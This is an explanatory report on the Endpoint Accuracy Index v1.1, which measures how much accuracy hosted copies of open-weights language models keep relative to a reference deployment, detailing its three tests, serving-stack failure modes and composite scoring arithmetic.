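# The Artificial Analysis Endpoint Accuracy Index, version 1.1

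## Endpoints, providers and the November 2026 release

On 9 November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, which measures how much of its accuracy a language model keeps when a company hosts it and sells access over the internet. The index covers 103 hosted copies of six models. Of these, 24 scored lower than a copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself, by a statistically significant margin. The tests detected no difference for the other 79.

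Anyone can download the six models, so every host can start from the same files, but their results still differ. Artificial Analysis runs three tests on each hosted copy (tool use, hard reasoning, and recall over long documents), scores each as a percentage of the result from its own copy of the model, and averages the three. A host that scores 80 is therefore a fifth less accurate, on average, than the company's copy. The company took its measurements between 8 October and 4 November 2026 and dates each one because hosts keep changing their software.

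### Open weights and rented models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that stay fixed afterwards. An open-weights model is one whose developer has published the weights. Artificial Analysis prefers this term to "open source" because many of these models' licences do not meet the full definition of open-source software.

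Permission to run a model is of little use without the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters by Artificial Analysis' count, though only 104 billion of them are active at any one step. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weights alone take up about 1.6 terabytes, and Artificial Analysis runs its own copy across sixteen Nvidia GB200 processors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is far smaller. Artificial Analysis (2025) described it as the most intelligent model that fits on a single Nvidia H100, which is still a data-centre chip.

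Most users therefore rent from a provider, a company that runs the model on its own or hired machines. Providers sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They usually charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model handles as a number. Soon after gpt-oss-120b came out, the median provider charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens. Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, the text they generate before the answer while working towards it. On hard questions this can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and each one occupies the provider's hardware. A provider can save money by storing the weights less precisely, rewriting the code that computes with them, or cutting long responses short, but any of these may reduce accuracy.

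An endpoint is one hosted instance of a model that customers can reach through an API. Some providers sell the same model through several endpoints. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 28 endpoints from 24 providers for GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Baseten, for instance, sells a standard endpoint and a "FAST" one, at different speeds and prices. Z.ai is also listed as a provider because it hosts its own model. The index scores each endpoint separately, so a poor result for one of Baseten's endpoints would not affect the other's score.

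### The path of a request

The serving stack is the software and settings between a model's weights and the customer that turn a request into a response. Suppose a travel company's program sends a hosted gpt-oss-120b a request to cancel a booking. The request contains the traveler's message, a description of a cancellation tool that takes a booking number as text, and a setting for high reasoning effort.

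Before the model can read this bundle, a chat template has to flatten it into one continuous text, with special markers to separate the instructions, the tool description and the customer's message. The template has to reproduce the layout of the conversations the model was trained on. For gpt-oss, the text even includes the effort setting, which the documentation of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, gives as a line reading "Reasoning: high". If the serving software loses that line, the model still answers, but with less reasoning, and the customer gets no error message. The template that comes with a download can also be wrong. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reported several differences between the template published with gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's specification.

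A tokenizer then converts the text into tokens and passes them to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. vLLM and SGLang are the common public engines, and some providers write their own. The engine may keep the weights at the precision the developer released or quantize them, which means storing them in fewer bits. At each step, the engine computes a score for every token that could come next.

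The engine then samples a token at random, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the top candidates. The engine adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, generating the reasoning and then the answer. To keep temperature from distorting its comparison, Artificial Analysis uses the value the developer recommends, or 0.6 for reasoning models where the developer recommends none, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

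The cycle can end early if it reaches the context window, which limits how much text the model can take into account at once, or the output cap, which limits how much it can generate in one response, including reasoning. Providers partly determine both limits. Among the GLM-5.3 endpoints, context windows range from 164,000 to one million tokens.

The parser runs last. The engine produces a single stream of text, and the parser has to find where the reasoning ends, which part is the answer, and whether there is a tool call. In the travel example, it must extract the name of the cancellation tool and the booking number, and return the number as text, as the tool requires. If it returns a numeric value instead, the cancellation can fail even though the model chose the right action. Providers also return the reasoning in different ways. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on the Mozilla.ai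 blog, presents a software library that puts the reasoning of gpt-oss in the same field regardless of the host.

The customer sees only the final output. Because sampling is random, one odd answer proves little. A fault in the template or the parser can also look much like a weak model.

### gpt-oss-120b in August 2025

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as reasoning models whose reasoning effort users can adjust. Providers such as Groq, Cerebras, Fireworks and Together AI offered endpoints almost at once, and users soon noticed that the endpoints performed differently. In *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*, ndurner (2025) recorded on 7 August that Together AI had done best in one user's benchmark and Groq had done badly, and on 12 August that Amazon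 and Microsoft's Azure ranked low.

Artificial Analysis tested the larger model on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, with 32 runs per provider at high reasoning effort. Willison (2025) republished the median scores on 15 August in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita and Together AI all scored 93.3%, followed by Parasail at 90.0%, Groq at 86.7%, Amazon at 83.3%, Azure at 80.0% and CompactifAI at 36.7%. The two 2025 papers have 30 questions in total, so the six leaders typically got 28 right, Azure 24 and CompactifAI 11.

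Two of the low scores had plausible explanations. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which it advertises as being as accurate as the originals. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure's servers ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request fell back to medium. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure had risen to 93.3%, as had Groq. Google's Vertex service entered the chart at 83.3%. Amazon scored 80.0%, one question lower than before, which is too small a change to conclude much from.

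Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a well-known blog on language models, argued that developers tend to publish weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave the rest to others, and that even customers who know how a provider has quantized a model cannot predict how well it will perform. He called for a conformance suite, a published set of cases that any provider or customer could run to check an installation. Such a suite is hard to design because language models can answer the same prompt differently, even at a temperature of zero, so the cases cannot each require one exact answer. OpenAI had already added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss code repository to help providers check such things as their tool-calling templates. The test catches clear implementation mistakes but does not measure how much accuracy a customer loses.

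The Endpoint Accuracy Index compares an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model by running each test several times on both and calculating whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Unlike the mathematics papers, it also covers long documents and tool use, including tool calling, which Willison had singled out as especially easy for a provider to get wrong. Endpoints for the same model still differ under version 1.1, with those for gpt-oss-120b ranging from 78% to 104% of the reference.

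### The company behind the index

Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project. Micah Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and found that nobody was independently comparing models on quality, price and speed together. He and George Cameron built a website to do this, launched it publicly in January 2024, and now run the company from San Francisco. The company says it benchmarks more than 100 inference providers and 1,000 endpoints. Its backers include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which forwards users' requests to many of the same providers.

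The public website is free, and Artificial Analysis makes its money from paid services. Its page *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription at $417 a month per seat, and larger contracts that add workshops, advice and custom benchmarking of models, inference services and hardware. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an episode of a podcast for AI engineers, the founders named two main groups of customers: enterprises that want help choosing AI products, and companies that build AI and pay for private benchmarks. Artificial Analysis also invites model developers to ask about private benchmarking and support for their launches.

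A company with an endpoint in the index may therefore also be a client of Artificial Analysis. Baseten, Cerebras, Fireworks, Groq, Nebius and SambaNova all host models that the index covers, and Artificial Analysis lists them among the organisations that publicly cite its work, though an organisation can cite a benchmark without paying for it. Artificial Analysis's stated policy is that providers cannot buy results, changes of method or a place on the website. Hill-Smith also described a "mystery shopper" practice, in which staff rerun benchmarks through accounts that do not carry the company's name, so that a developer cannot reserve a better version of its model for the testers. He was talking about private endpoints that developers supply before a launch, and the published methodology of the Endpoint Accuracy Index does not specify which accounts run its tests.

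Outsiders have to take these policies largely on trust. The baseline is easier to check because Artificial Analysis publishes the hardware, software and main launch settings of the copies it runs itself, so anyone with comparable machines could set up their own.

### Versions and coverage

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 1.0 on 4 August 2026 with three models: gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It said it would add Kimi K3 soon, and it added both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 before November. GLM-5.3 could hardly have been included at launch because, as the research firm SemiAnalysis noted when the model appeared in August, Z.ai was still two weeks from publishing the weights and was providing access through its own services.

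| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4 Pro; later also GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, Muse Spark Open |
| Long-context test: runs per question | 10 | 25 |
| Long-context test: marking | Original answer keys and grading model | Two answer keys corrected, newer grading model |
| Tool-calling and reasoning tests | 3 and 10 runs | No change |

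The extra runs narrow the margin of error on the long-context test, which had been the widest of the three.

A model enters the index once enough providers serve it, and leaves when a newer version in the same family supersedes it. Artificial Analysis also gives priority to models in wide production use. It does not specify how many providers are enough, but Muse Spark Open was included with five endpoints, while GLM-5.3 has 26. The term "family" is also loose, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 replaced a Pro model, while GLM-5.3 and its Flash variant are both in the index. The oldest member is gpt-oss-120b, which has been in both versions of the index.

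Kimi K3 shows why a newer release does not always replace an older one. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* marks the model as deprecated and recommends Kimi K3.1 Pro, but still displays K3's accuracy under version 1.1. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the leading models on 27 October, Moonshot had not released the weights of K3.1 Pro, so other providers could not download them.

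## The three tests and what each can detect

The suite draws on three existing benchmarks. BFCL-500 tests tool calling, HLE-250 tests hard reasoning, and AA-LCR-25 tests the handling of long documents. The number in each name is the number of tasks or questions. Artificial Analysis picked subsets that separate endpoints by how they serve the model, and it favoured difficult material, so the scores can exaggerate the differences many customers would notice. For example, an endpoint that cuts off every response after 16,000 tokens does badly on HLE-250, but someone who uses it to summarise emails may never reach the limit.

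### BFCL-500: tool calling

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether a model can use software tools. Each task gives the model a user's request and descriptions of one or more tools. For example, a library might have a tool that reserves a book and takes the copy number as text. If a reader asks for copy 00417, the correct response is one call to that tool with the argument "00417". If the parser returns a number instead, as in the travel example, the library's software looks for copy 417.

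Other tasks offer several tools but only one that fits, or need several parallel calls in one response. In multi-turn tasks the user makes a series of requests, and later calls can depend on the results of earlier ones. In irrelevance tasks none of the tools can help, and the model passes by not calling any.

A script grades the model's tool calls by comparing them with the expected ones, or by executing them and checking the outcome. Artificial Analysis sends the tool descriptions through the endpoint's own tool-calling interface and lets the model decide whether to call one, so the result depends on the template and the parser as well as the model. The test can detect an endpoint that limits the number of tools, misreads their descriptions, returns arguments in the wrong format or runs out of context.

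The subset contains more multi-turn and parallel tasks than a proportional sample would, which makes small faults easier to see. If a parser corrupts one call in twenty at random, and a task needs five calls, all five are intact in only 77% of attempts (0.95 to the fifth power). The 5% fault therefore makes 23% of these tasks fail, while a customer whose program makes one call at a time would lose only 5%. Irrelevance tasks make faults harder to see, because a parser that loses every tool call still passes them. Even a total failure of tool calling would therefore not reduce the score to zero.

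Artificial Analysis left out the Java and JavaScript tasks, the tasks that need memory or web search, and a category called live relevance. It considered these categories too easy for current models, too expensive to run, or otherwise unhelpful for distinguishing endpoints. The remaining 500 tasks all run offline, so a change in a search engine's results cannot be mistaken for a change in the endpoint.

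### HLE-250: hard reasoning

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. The organisers selected questions partly by trying them on models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1. Artificial Analysis warns that this may bias the exam against those models, but the index includes none of them. HLE-250 takes 250 HLE questions without images, again with extra weight on the harder ones.

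Each question has a short answer that the model either writes out or picks from a list. A much easier question of the same form would be "Up to isomorphism, how many groups of order 16 are non-abelian?", with 9 as the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' standard version of the exam prompts the model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score.

A second language model marks the responses, because a script that compared text would reject some correct answers. For example, "Nine", "9" and "14 groups minus the 5 abelian ones leaves 9" are all correct, but their text differs. The marking model receives the question, the response and the key, extracts the final answer from the response and judges whether it matches the key. It is instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. If it finds no final answer, it records "None", and the response counts as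 wrong.

That rule makes HLE-250 sensitive to anything that stops a response early. A model that reaches an output cap just before its conclusion scores zero, the same as a model that could not solve the problem. The test also detects endpoints that make the model reason less than the customer requested. Quantization can lower the score too, because a long chain of reasoning gives small numerical errors many chances to cause a mistake. The accuracy figure alone cannot distinguish these causes, so an investigator also has to check how many tokens the endpoint generated and whether its responses were complete.

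### AA-LCR-25: long documents

Artificial Analysis (2025) created the third benchmark, Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR). It consists of 100 questions about 30 sets of real documents, such as company reports, government consultations and legal texts, averaging 99,325 tokens per set. A typical question might come with the annual reports of several companies and ask which of those that raised their dividend had reduced its debt most relative to revenue. The model has to find several figures on different pages, rule out some of the companies and do a calculation, so the test measures more than "long-context recall", the index's label for it.

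More than a dozen undergraduates on short contracts wrote or checked the questions. They tried the questions on three weaker models and kept ones that those models failed. Human testers then typically got 40% to 60% right on their first attempt. For each question, at least one tester answered correctly, and the testers mostly agreed with the official answers once they saw them.

AA-LCR-25 uses 25 of the harder questions. As in HLE, a language model marks the answers, but its instruction is simpler. It is told to reply "CORRECT" if the answer is consistent with the official one and "INCORRECT" if not.

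The test mainly exposes endpoints that cannot handle a long input. A model needs a context window of at least 128,000 tokens to take it, and at that size only about 28,000 tokens remain for reasoning and the answer. The exact number left depends on the model, because Artificial Analysis measured the documents with one of OpenAI's tokenizers and other tokenizers split the same text differently. An endpoint with too little room may return an empty response, or it may drop part of the documents. Dropped text is harder for a customer to notice because the model can still write a fluent answer from the rest.

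### Workload and weight

The number of answers each endpoint has to give on a test is the number of questions times the number of runs. Each test makes up a third of the composite, so a single question's weight is one third divided by the number of questions in its test.

| Test | Questions × runs | Attempts per endpoint | Weight of one question in the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | 500 × 3 | 1,500 | 0.07% |
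| HLE-250 | 250 × 10 | 2,500 | 0.13% |
| AA-LCR-25 | 25 × 25 | 625 | 1.33% |

The long-context test has the fewest attempts but by far the most input text. Each of its 625 attempts uses about 100,000 input tokens, for a total of about 62.5 million per endpoint. Version 1.0 ran each question ten times and used 25 million. At $0.15 per million tokens, the median price for gpt-oss-120b soon after its release, the current test would cost about $9 per endpoint. Larger models cost more, and the index covers 103 endpoints.

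Weighting the tests equally gives their individual questions very different weights. One long-context question counts as much as ten HLE questions or twenty BFCL tasks, before Artificial Analysis divides by the reference scores. The extra runs in version 1.1 repeat the same 25 questions, so running a question 25 times does not correct an error in its answer key.

### The corrected answer keys

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revision of AA-LCR, the long-context test, that clarified the grading instructions and corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer keys. The revision changed 16 of the 100 keys. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had also replaced the models that grade the tests in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models. After a comparison with human judgments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-4o as the grader for HLE and a Qwen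 model as the grader for AA-LCR.

The Endpoint Accuracy Index launched two days before that change of grader and made the same change in November. The newer grading model in version 1.1 is presumably GPT-5.6 Luna, though the index's methodology does not name the model that grades HLE-250.

Artificial Analysis calls the dataset version 1.1 in the release announcement but 1.1.1 in the methodology. The two questions whose keys version 1.1 corrected may be the only ones of the original 16 in the 25-question subset. A random quarter of the test would contain four of the 16 on average, so two would not be surprising. Alternatively, 1.1.1 may be a later patch that fixed two more. Both documents describe the correction as a change to AA-LCR-25, which suggests that both questions are in the subset, but neither document identifies them.

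If both questions with new answer keys are in the test, they make up 8% of it, and a model that had always answered them correctly would gain 8 percentage points without any change in its behaviour. The new grader may also accept some answers that the old one rejected. When the Intelligence Index switched to the new grader, scores rose slightly overall, and one model gained 2.7 points. Raw long-context scores from the two versions of the endpoint index are therefore not comparable.

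Percentages of the reference should have moved less, because the reference benefits from the same corrections. The composite moved by an average of 1.6 points across 45 endpoints scored under both versions. That figure also includes the effect of the extra runs, so the new keys alone probably had a smaller effect.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has had more public criticism. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientific research, reported that published papers directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% (±3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers later had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the disagreement rate at about 18%. These figures cover only part of the exam, and mathematics questions may well have fewer errors.

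HLE-250 could have a higher share of wrong answer keys than a random sample would, because good models keep "failing" a question with a wrong key, which makes it look difficult. But Artificial Analysis' own copy of GLM-5.3 matches the key in 63.6% of its HLE-250 answers, so at most 91 of the 250 questions can have keys that this model never matches. Many of those 91 are presumably just hard.

Wrong answer keys are a serious problem for a ranking of models, since a better model can lose marks for being right. They matter much less for the Endpoint Accuracy Index. Suppose 25 of the 250 questions have wrong keys, and neither the endpoint nor the reference matches them. If the reference gets 150 of the other questions right and the endpoint gets 120, the raw scores are 60% and 48%, so the endpoint's score is 80% of the reference's. Without the 25 bad questions, the raw scores would be 66.7% and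 53.3%, and the ratio would still be 80%. The bad questions waste money and make the test less precise, but they don't favour either the endpoint or the reference.

The cancellation is imperfect because a wrong answer key sometimes lists a common mistake as the correct answer. A model that reasons at full length might avoid the mistake and lose the mark, while the same model with less reasoning makes it and gains the mark. A faulty endpoint would then look slightly better than it is. Ten such questions could shift the raw score by at most 4 points, enough to hide a mild loss of reasoning but not a severe output cap, which can lower the score by more than 50 points.

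Mistakes by the grading model mostly cancel out too, because both sets of answers come from the same weights and should have much the same style. In a comparison between two different models, the grader may mark one down for how it phrases its answers.

### Tests that no longer rank models

On 27 October 2026, less than two weeks before the release of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped AA-LCR from the Intelligence Index and replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. The Endpoint Accuracy Index still uses the two retired tests, since checking endpoints requires different things from a test than ranking models does.

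In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 led AA-LCR with 69%. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* page now score 88.7%, 88.3% and 86.3%, which leaves little room to separate them, but high scores are useful for finding faults. Kimi K3, which is in the endpoint index, leads with 88.7%. If a provider's software ruined a random tenth of the model's answers, its score on the full test would drop by almost 9 points.

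The newer tests would often be worse for this purpose. Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench-Science, in which models carry out scientific research tasks on a computer, to the Intelligence Index in October. Most open-weights models it tried scored under 10%. A fault that ruined a tenth of the correct answers would lower such a score by less than one percentage point, and distinguishing that from chance would take a great many runs. A test can also become too easy, so that even a badly served model passes and the test can't detect the fault. BFCL-500 leaves out some BFCL categories partly for this reason.

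HLE-Diamond would be a more plausible replacement, since it has better answer keys. But 272 of its questions include images, and half of its questions test knowledge, which probably depends less on the long reasoning that output caps interrupt. Changing the questions would also make new results impossible to compare directly with earlier HLE-250 results.

Artificial Analysis has also been moving its model ranking towards private questions, which developers cannot train on. In September it marked both HLE and AA-LCR as not private. If a model was trained on the answers, neither the endpoint nor the reference gains an unfair advantage, because the training affects both. But the test becomes less sensitive, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it even when the endpoint has discarded half the documents. A dishonest provider could also recognise public questions and handle them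 with more care than ordinary customers' requests, which would be harder to do with private questions.

### What the suite leaves out

All three tests use only text, so an endpoint could shrink or garble every image it receives and still score 100. Artificial Analysis launches its reference copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with an option that loads only the language part of the model.

The endpoint suite also doesn't test coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps. In the Intelligence Index, such agents can take up to 500 steps on a single task. BFCL's multi-turn tasks are the most similar part of the endpoint suite, but they are much shorter. A fault that affects one call in a thousand would barely change the BFCL-500 score, but it would occur at least once in about 39% of 500-call sessions. Long sessions also fill the context window. Some GLM-5.3 endpoints offer a million tokens,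 and AA-LCR-25 uses about a tenth of that, so the suite would not detect problems that begin at 300,000 tokens.

The tests also run each endpoint in its highest reasoning mode. Many customers choose a lower setting to save time and money, and an endpoint might handle that setting badly while doing well at the highest one.

The suite also does not measure safety behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime. Quantization or a changed system prompt could make an endpoint refuse more or less often than the original model. A provider can also add its own filter in front of the model, but this would affect the index only if the filter blocked harmless requests, for instance by misclassifying an exam question about toxins as a request to make one.

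## The reference deployment and the percentage score

Each score in the Endpoint Accuracy Index is a fraction whose denominator comes from the reference, Artificial Analysis' own copy of the model. All the endpoints for a model share one reference, so a fault that lowered the reference's score would make every host look better than it is, and a reference score that was high by chance would make every host look worse.

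### How Artificial Analysis sets up its own copies

Artificial Analysis downloads the developer's official weights from Hugging Face and loads them into vLLM or SGLang. It takes the launch settings from the developer's instructions and from the recipes that vLLM and SGLang publish for individual models. It uses the highest precision they recommend.

Endpoint results can follow a model's release within weeks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the weights of Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October, and Artificial Analysis had results for five endpoints by 4 November.

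| Model | Engine | Nvidia processors | Precision of weights | Precision of cache | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | vLLM 0.31.0 | 4 GB200 | MXFP4 experts, FP8 elsewhere | FP8 | Off |
| GLM-5.3 | SGLang 0.5.18 | 8 B200 | FP8 | FP8 | On |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | SGLang 0.5.21 | 4 GB200 | FP8 | FP8 | Off |
| gpt-oss-120b | SGLang 0.5.13 | 8 B200 | MXFP4 experts, BF16 elsewhere | BF16 | Not listed |
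| Kimi K3 | SGLang 0.5.16 | 8 B300 | MXFP4 experts, BF16 elsewhere | Not listed | Off |
| Muse Spark Open | SGLang, development build | 16 GB200 | BF16 | Not listed | Not listed |

BF16 and FP8 are number formats of 16 and 8 bits. MXFP4 uses 4 bits per number, plus one scaling factor for each block of 32 numbers. The "experts" are parallel subnetworks, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. In Muse Spark Open, for example, 42 billion of the 816 billion parameters are active at a time. Experts hold most of the parameters in these models, so compressing the experts saves the most memory.

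A host that serves GLM-5.3 at 4 bits has compressed it further than the reference, because the official weights have 8 bits. This isn't true of a host that serves gpt-oss-120b with 4-bit experts, because the official weights already have them.

The cache in the table is the key-value cache, where the engine keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed to avoid recomputing them. It grows with the length of the text, and storing it in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its memory use. Any resulting loss of accuracy would probably be largest on AA-LCR-25, with its 100,000 tokens of documents. Three of the references use an 8-bit cache, so a host with a 16-bit cache would run the model more precisely in that respect than Artificial Analysis does. The DeepSeek model also uses an index to choose which earlier tokens to attend to, and its reference keeps part of that index in 4 bits.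 An error there could make the model skip the passage a question depends on.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast component predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them together, which saves time. Under the standard rule for accepting predictions, this doesn't change the probability of any output, so it should not make the GLM-5.3 reference less accurate. The answers could still change if there is a bug or if a looser rule accepts near misses to gain speed.

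The GLM-5.3 reference also has a lower length limit than most GLM-5.3 hosts, at 262,144 tokens compared with a million. A set of long documents leaves the reference about 160,000 tokens for reasoning, so most hosts could in principle finish a very long chain of reasoning that the reference could not.

The choice of processor should matter less. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ in the last digits because of rounding. That can change an individual answer, but it should not consistently raise or lower accuracy unless the code has a bug.

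Each setup also names its parsers for reasoning and tool calls. SGLang's *tool parser* documentation warns that tool calling may fail or become inconsistent if the chat template does not match the one used in training.

For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis gives the exact revision of the files it downloaded. For the other three models it names only the repository, where the developer can change files after release, including the chat template. Someone who rebuilt the gpt-oss-120b reference today might therefore get a different template.

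### Settings for the test requests

Artificial Analysis runs each endpoint with the highest reasoning mode, longest output and largest context window it offers. The DeepSeek reference runs at an effort setting called "max" and the Muse Spark Open reference at "xhigh". If a host offers only a lower setting, Artificial Analysis still compares its endpoint with a reference at full effort. This makes sense for a customer who wants the best available answer, since that host cannot provide it. But the low score may then come from a deliberate restriction rather than a fault in the host's software.

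Artificial Analysis adjusts its tests for endpoints that lack certain features. By default the tests use streaming, in which the endpoint sends its response piece by piece as the model generates it, but Artificial Analysis turns streaming off for endpoints that do not support it. If an endpoint has no setting that lets the model decide whether to call a tool, the tests use the closest setting available.

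In multi-turn tool tasks with DeepSeek's model, the reference deployment receives the model's earlier reasoning with each new turn. If a host's software discarded that text, the model would lose the plan it had made a turn earlier.

An endpoint receives a composite, its overall index score, only when it has a current result on all three tests. Artificial Analysis uses the latest run of each test, so a composite can combine measurements from different days. If there are several runs of a test from the same day, it uses the one with the fewest failed tasks. This slightly favours hosts with intermittent errors, because it leaves out their worse runs, while customers cannot avoid the periods when errors occur.

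### Calculating the composite

If e is the endpoint's raw accuracy on a test and r is the reference's, the equal-weight average that Artificial Analysis calculates is:

composite = 100 × (1/3) × (e₁/r₁ + e₂/r₂ + e₃/r₃)

Two of the five Muse Spark Open endpoints return booking numbers and similar text arguments as numeric values. One of them scores 49.9% on BFCL-500, which is 84.4% of the reference's 59.1%. If it matched the reference on the other two tests, its composite would be (84.4 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3, or 94.8. The other endpoint, which scores 50.7% on BFCL-500, would get 95.3. The lowest published composite for the model is 93.4. Both endpoints are within 2 raw points of the reference on the other two tests, and small losses there would account for the difference.

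Because the composite is an average, it can make a severe failure look moderate. An endpoint that got every HLE-250 question wrong but matched the reference on the other tests would still score 66.7. One GLM-5.3 endpoint, which stops every response at 16,384 tokens, comes close to this. It scores 7.6% on HLE-250, which is 12% of the reference's 63.6%, so its composite would be 70.6 even if it matched the reference on the other tests. The lowest published composite for GLM-5.3 is 67.2. That score probably belongs to this endpoint, and if so, the endpoint also averaged about 5% below the reference on the other tests. A customer with hard mathematical problems would be badly misled by reading 67.2 as "two-thirds as good".

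The same thing can happen near the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis includes only endpoints with a composite of at least 90 in a chart comparing the cost and speed of GLM-5.3 Flash hosts. An endpoint that lost 30% of its accuracy on tool calling and none elsewhere would score exactly 90 and stay in the chart.

Dividing by the reference score also means that the same raw drop lowers the composite more on a test where the model does badly. A drop of d percentage points on one test lowers the composite by 100 × d/(3r) points, where r is the reference score as a percentage. The Muse Spark Open endpoint lost 9.2 points on BFCL-500, which lowered its composite by 5.2 points. At the August launch, Artificial Analysis reported a BFCL-500 score of 37% for the gpt-oss-120b reference, so the same 9.2-point drop would have lowered a gpt-oss-120b endpoint's composite by 8.3 points. On a test where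 the reference scored 90%, the drop would have lowered the composite by 3.4 points.

This is reasonable if the index is meant to measure how much of a model's ability an endpoint preserves. A model that completes 37 tasks in 100 and then loses nine of them has lost about a quarter of its ability. But dividing by a small reference score also enlarges random variation, so the composite is noisier for a model with a very low score on one of the tests.

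### Averaging before or after the division

The methodology page also describes a plain average of the three raw accuracies. Dividing the endpoint's raw average by the reference's raw average can give quite a different result from the composite. Suppose the reference scores 60%, 20% and 80% on the three tests, and an endpoint scores 60%, 10% and 80%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
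| Average of the three ratios | (100 + 50 + 100) ÷ 3 | 83.3 |
| Ratio of the two raw averages | 50 ÷ 53.3 | 93.8 |

The second method in effect weights each test by the reference's score on it. In this example, the test where the reference scores 20% would get an eighth of the weight, and the one where it scores 80% would get half. An endpoint could then do very badly on the hardest test and lose little of its overall score.

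Artificial Analysis uses the first method. The release announcement describes it in those words, and the methodology applies the equal weights to "the per-evaluation ratios" wherever a reference exists. The published results fit this method but do not rule out the other. For the GLM-5.3 endpoint with the 16,384-token cap, the average of ratios is at most 70.6. The announcement does not include the reference's AA-LCR-25 score, but if it were 70%, the ratio of averages would be 70.7. The two methods nearly agree here because GLM-5.3's known reference scores, 57.3% on BFCL-500 and 63.6% on HLE-250, are close together.

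### Scores above 100

Four of the six models have at least one endpoint above 100. The highest composite is 104.2, for an endpoint serving GLM-5.3 Flash. Amazon Bedrock's gpt-oss-120b endpoint scores 104%, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The formula has no cap, so a result above 100% on one test can also offset a result below 100% on another. An endpoint with results of 112%, 100% and 88% would have a composite of exactly 100.

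An endpoint can score above 100 by luck or because it runs the model better than the reference does. Luck is enough to explain the current scores above 100, since the average margin of error on the composite is ±4.3 points, including the reference's own uncertainty, and Artificial Analysis does not classify any endpoint as significantly above the reference. The GLM-5.3 Flash endpoint that scored 104.2 serves 4-bit weights, while the reference uses 8-bit weights. The lower precision is unlikely to have made the model more accurate, though some other part of that host's setup may be better.

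Bedrock is a slightly stronger candidate for a real advantage, since it also had the highest score under version 1.0, at 101%. But BFCL-500 and HLE-250 did not change between versions, and Artificial Analysis may have reused some of those results, so Bedrock's two top scores may rest partly on the same data. A fresh run of both Bedrock and the reference would be more informative. If Bedrock still led, mainly because of one test, an investigator could look for a cause, such as a more precise cache or more room for reasoning.

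Chance variation in the reference's score affects every endpoint compared with it. None of the 26 GLM-5.3 endpoints scores above 99.3, although 16 of them are statistically in line with the reference. If those 16 were really equal to the reference, and the reference had scored exactly its long-run average, each would have about an even chance of scoring above 100. The probability that none did would be about 1 in 65,000. Either the reference had somewhat lucky runs or it is slightly better than the hosts' endpoints. If its runs were lucky, all the GLM-5.3 scores are a little too low.

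A shift of this kind seems to have already happened for gpt-oss-120b. An older page in Portuguese, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking e análise de provedores de API*, still has the scores from version 1.0. Twelve hosts have exactly one score for each version, and 11 of them scored higher under version 1.1. Google rose from 72% to 78%, Nebius from 97% to 102% and Together AI from 77% to 81%. Only Parasail fell, from 98% to 97%. The twelve hosts gained 3 points on average.

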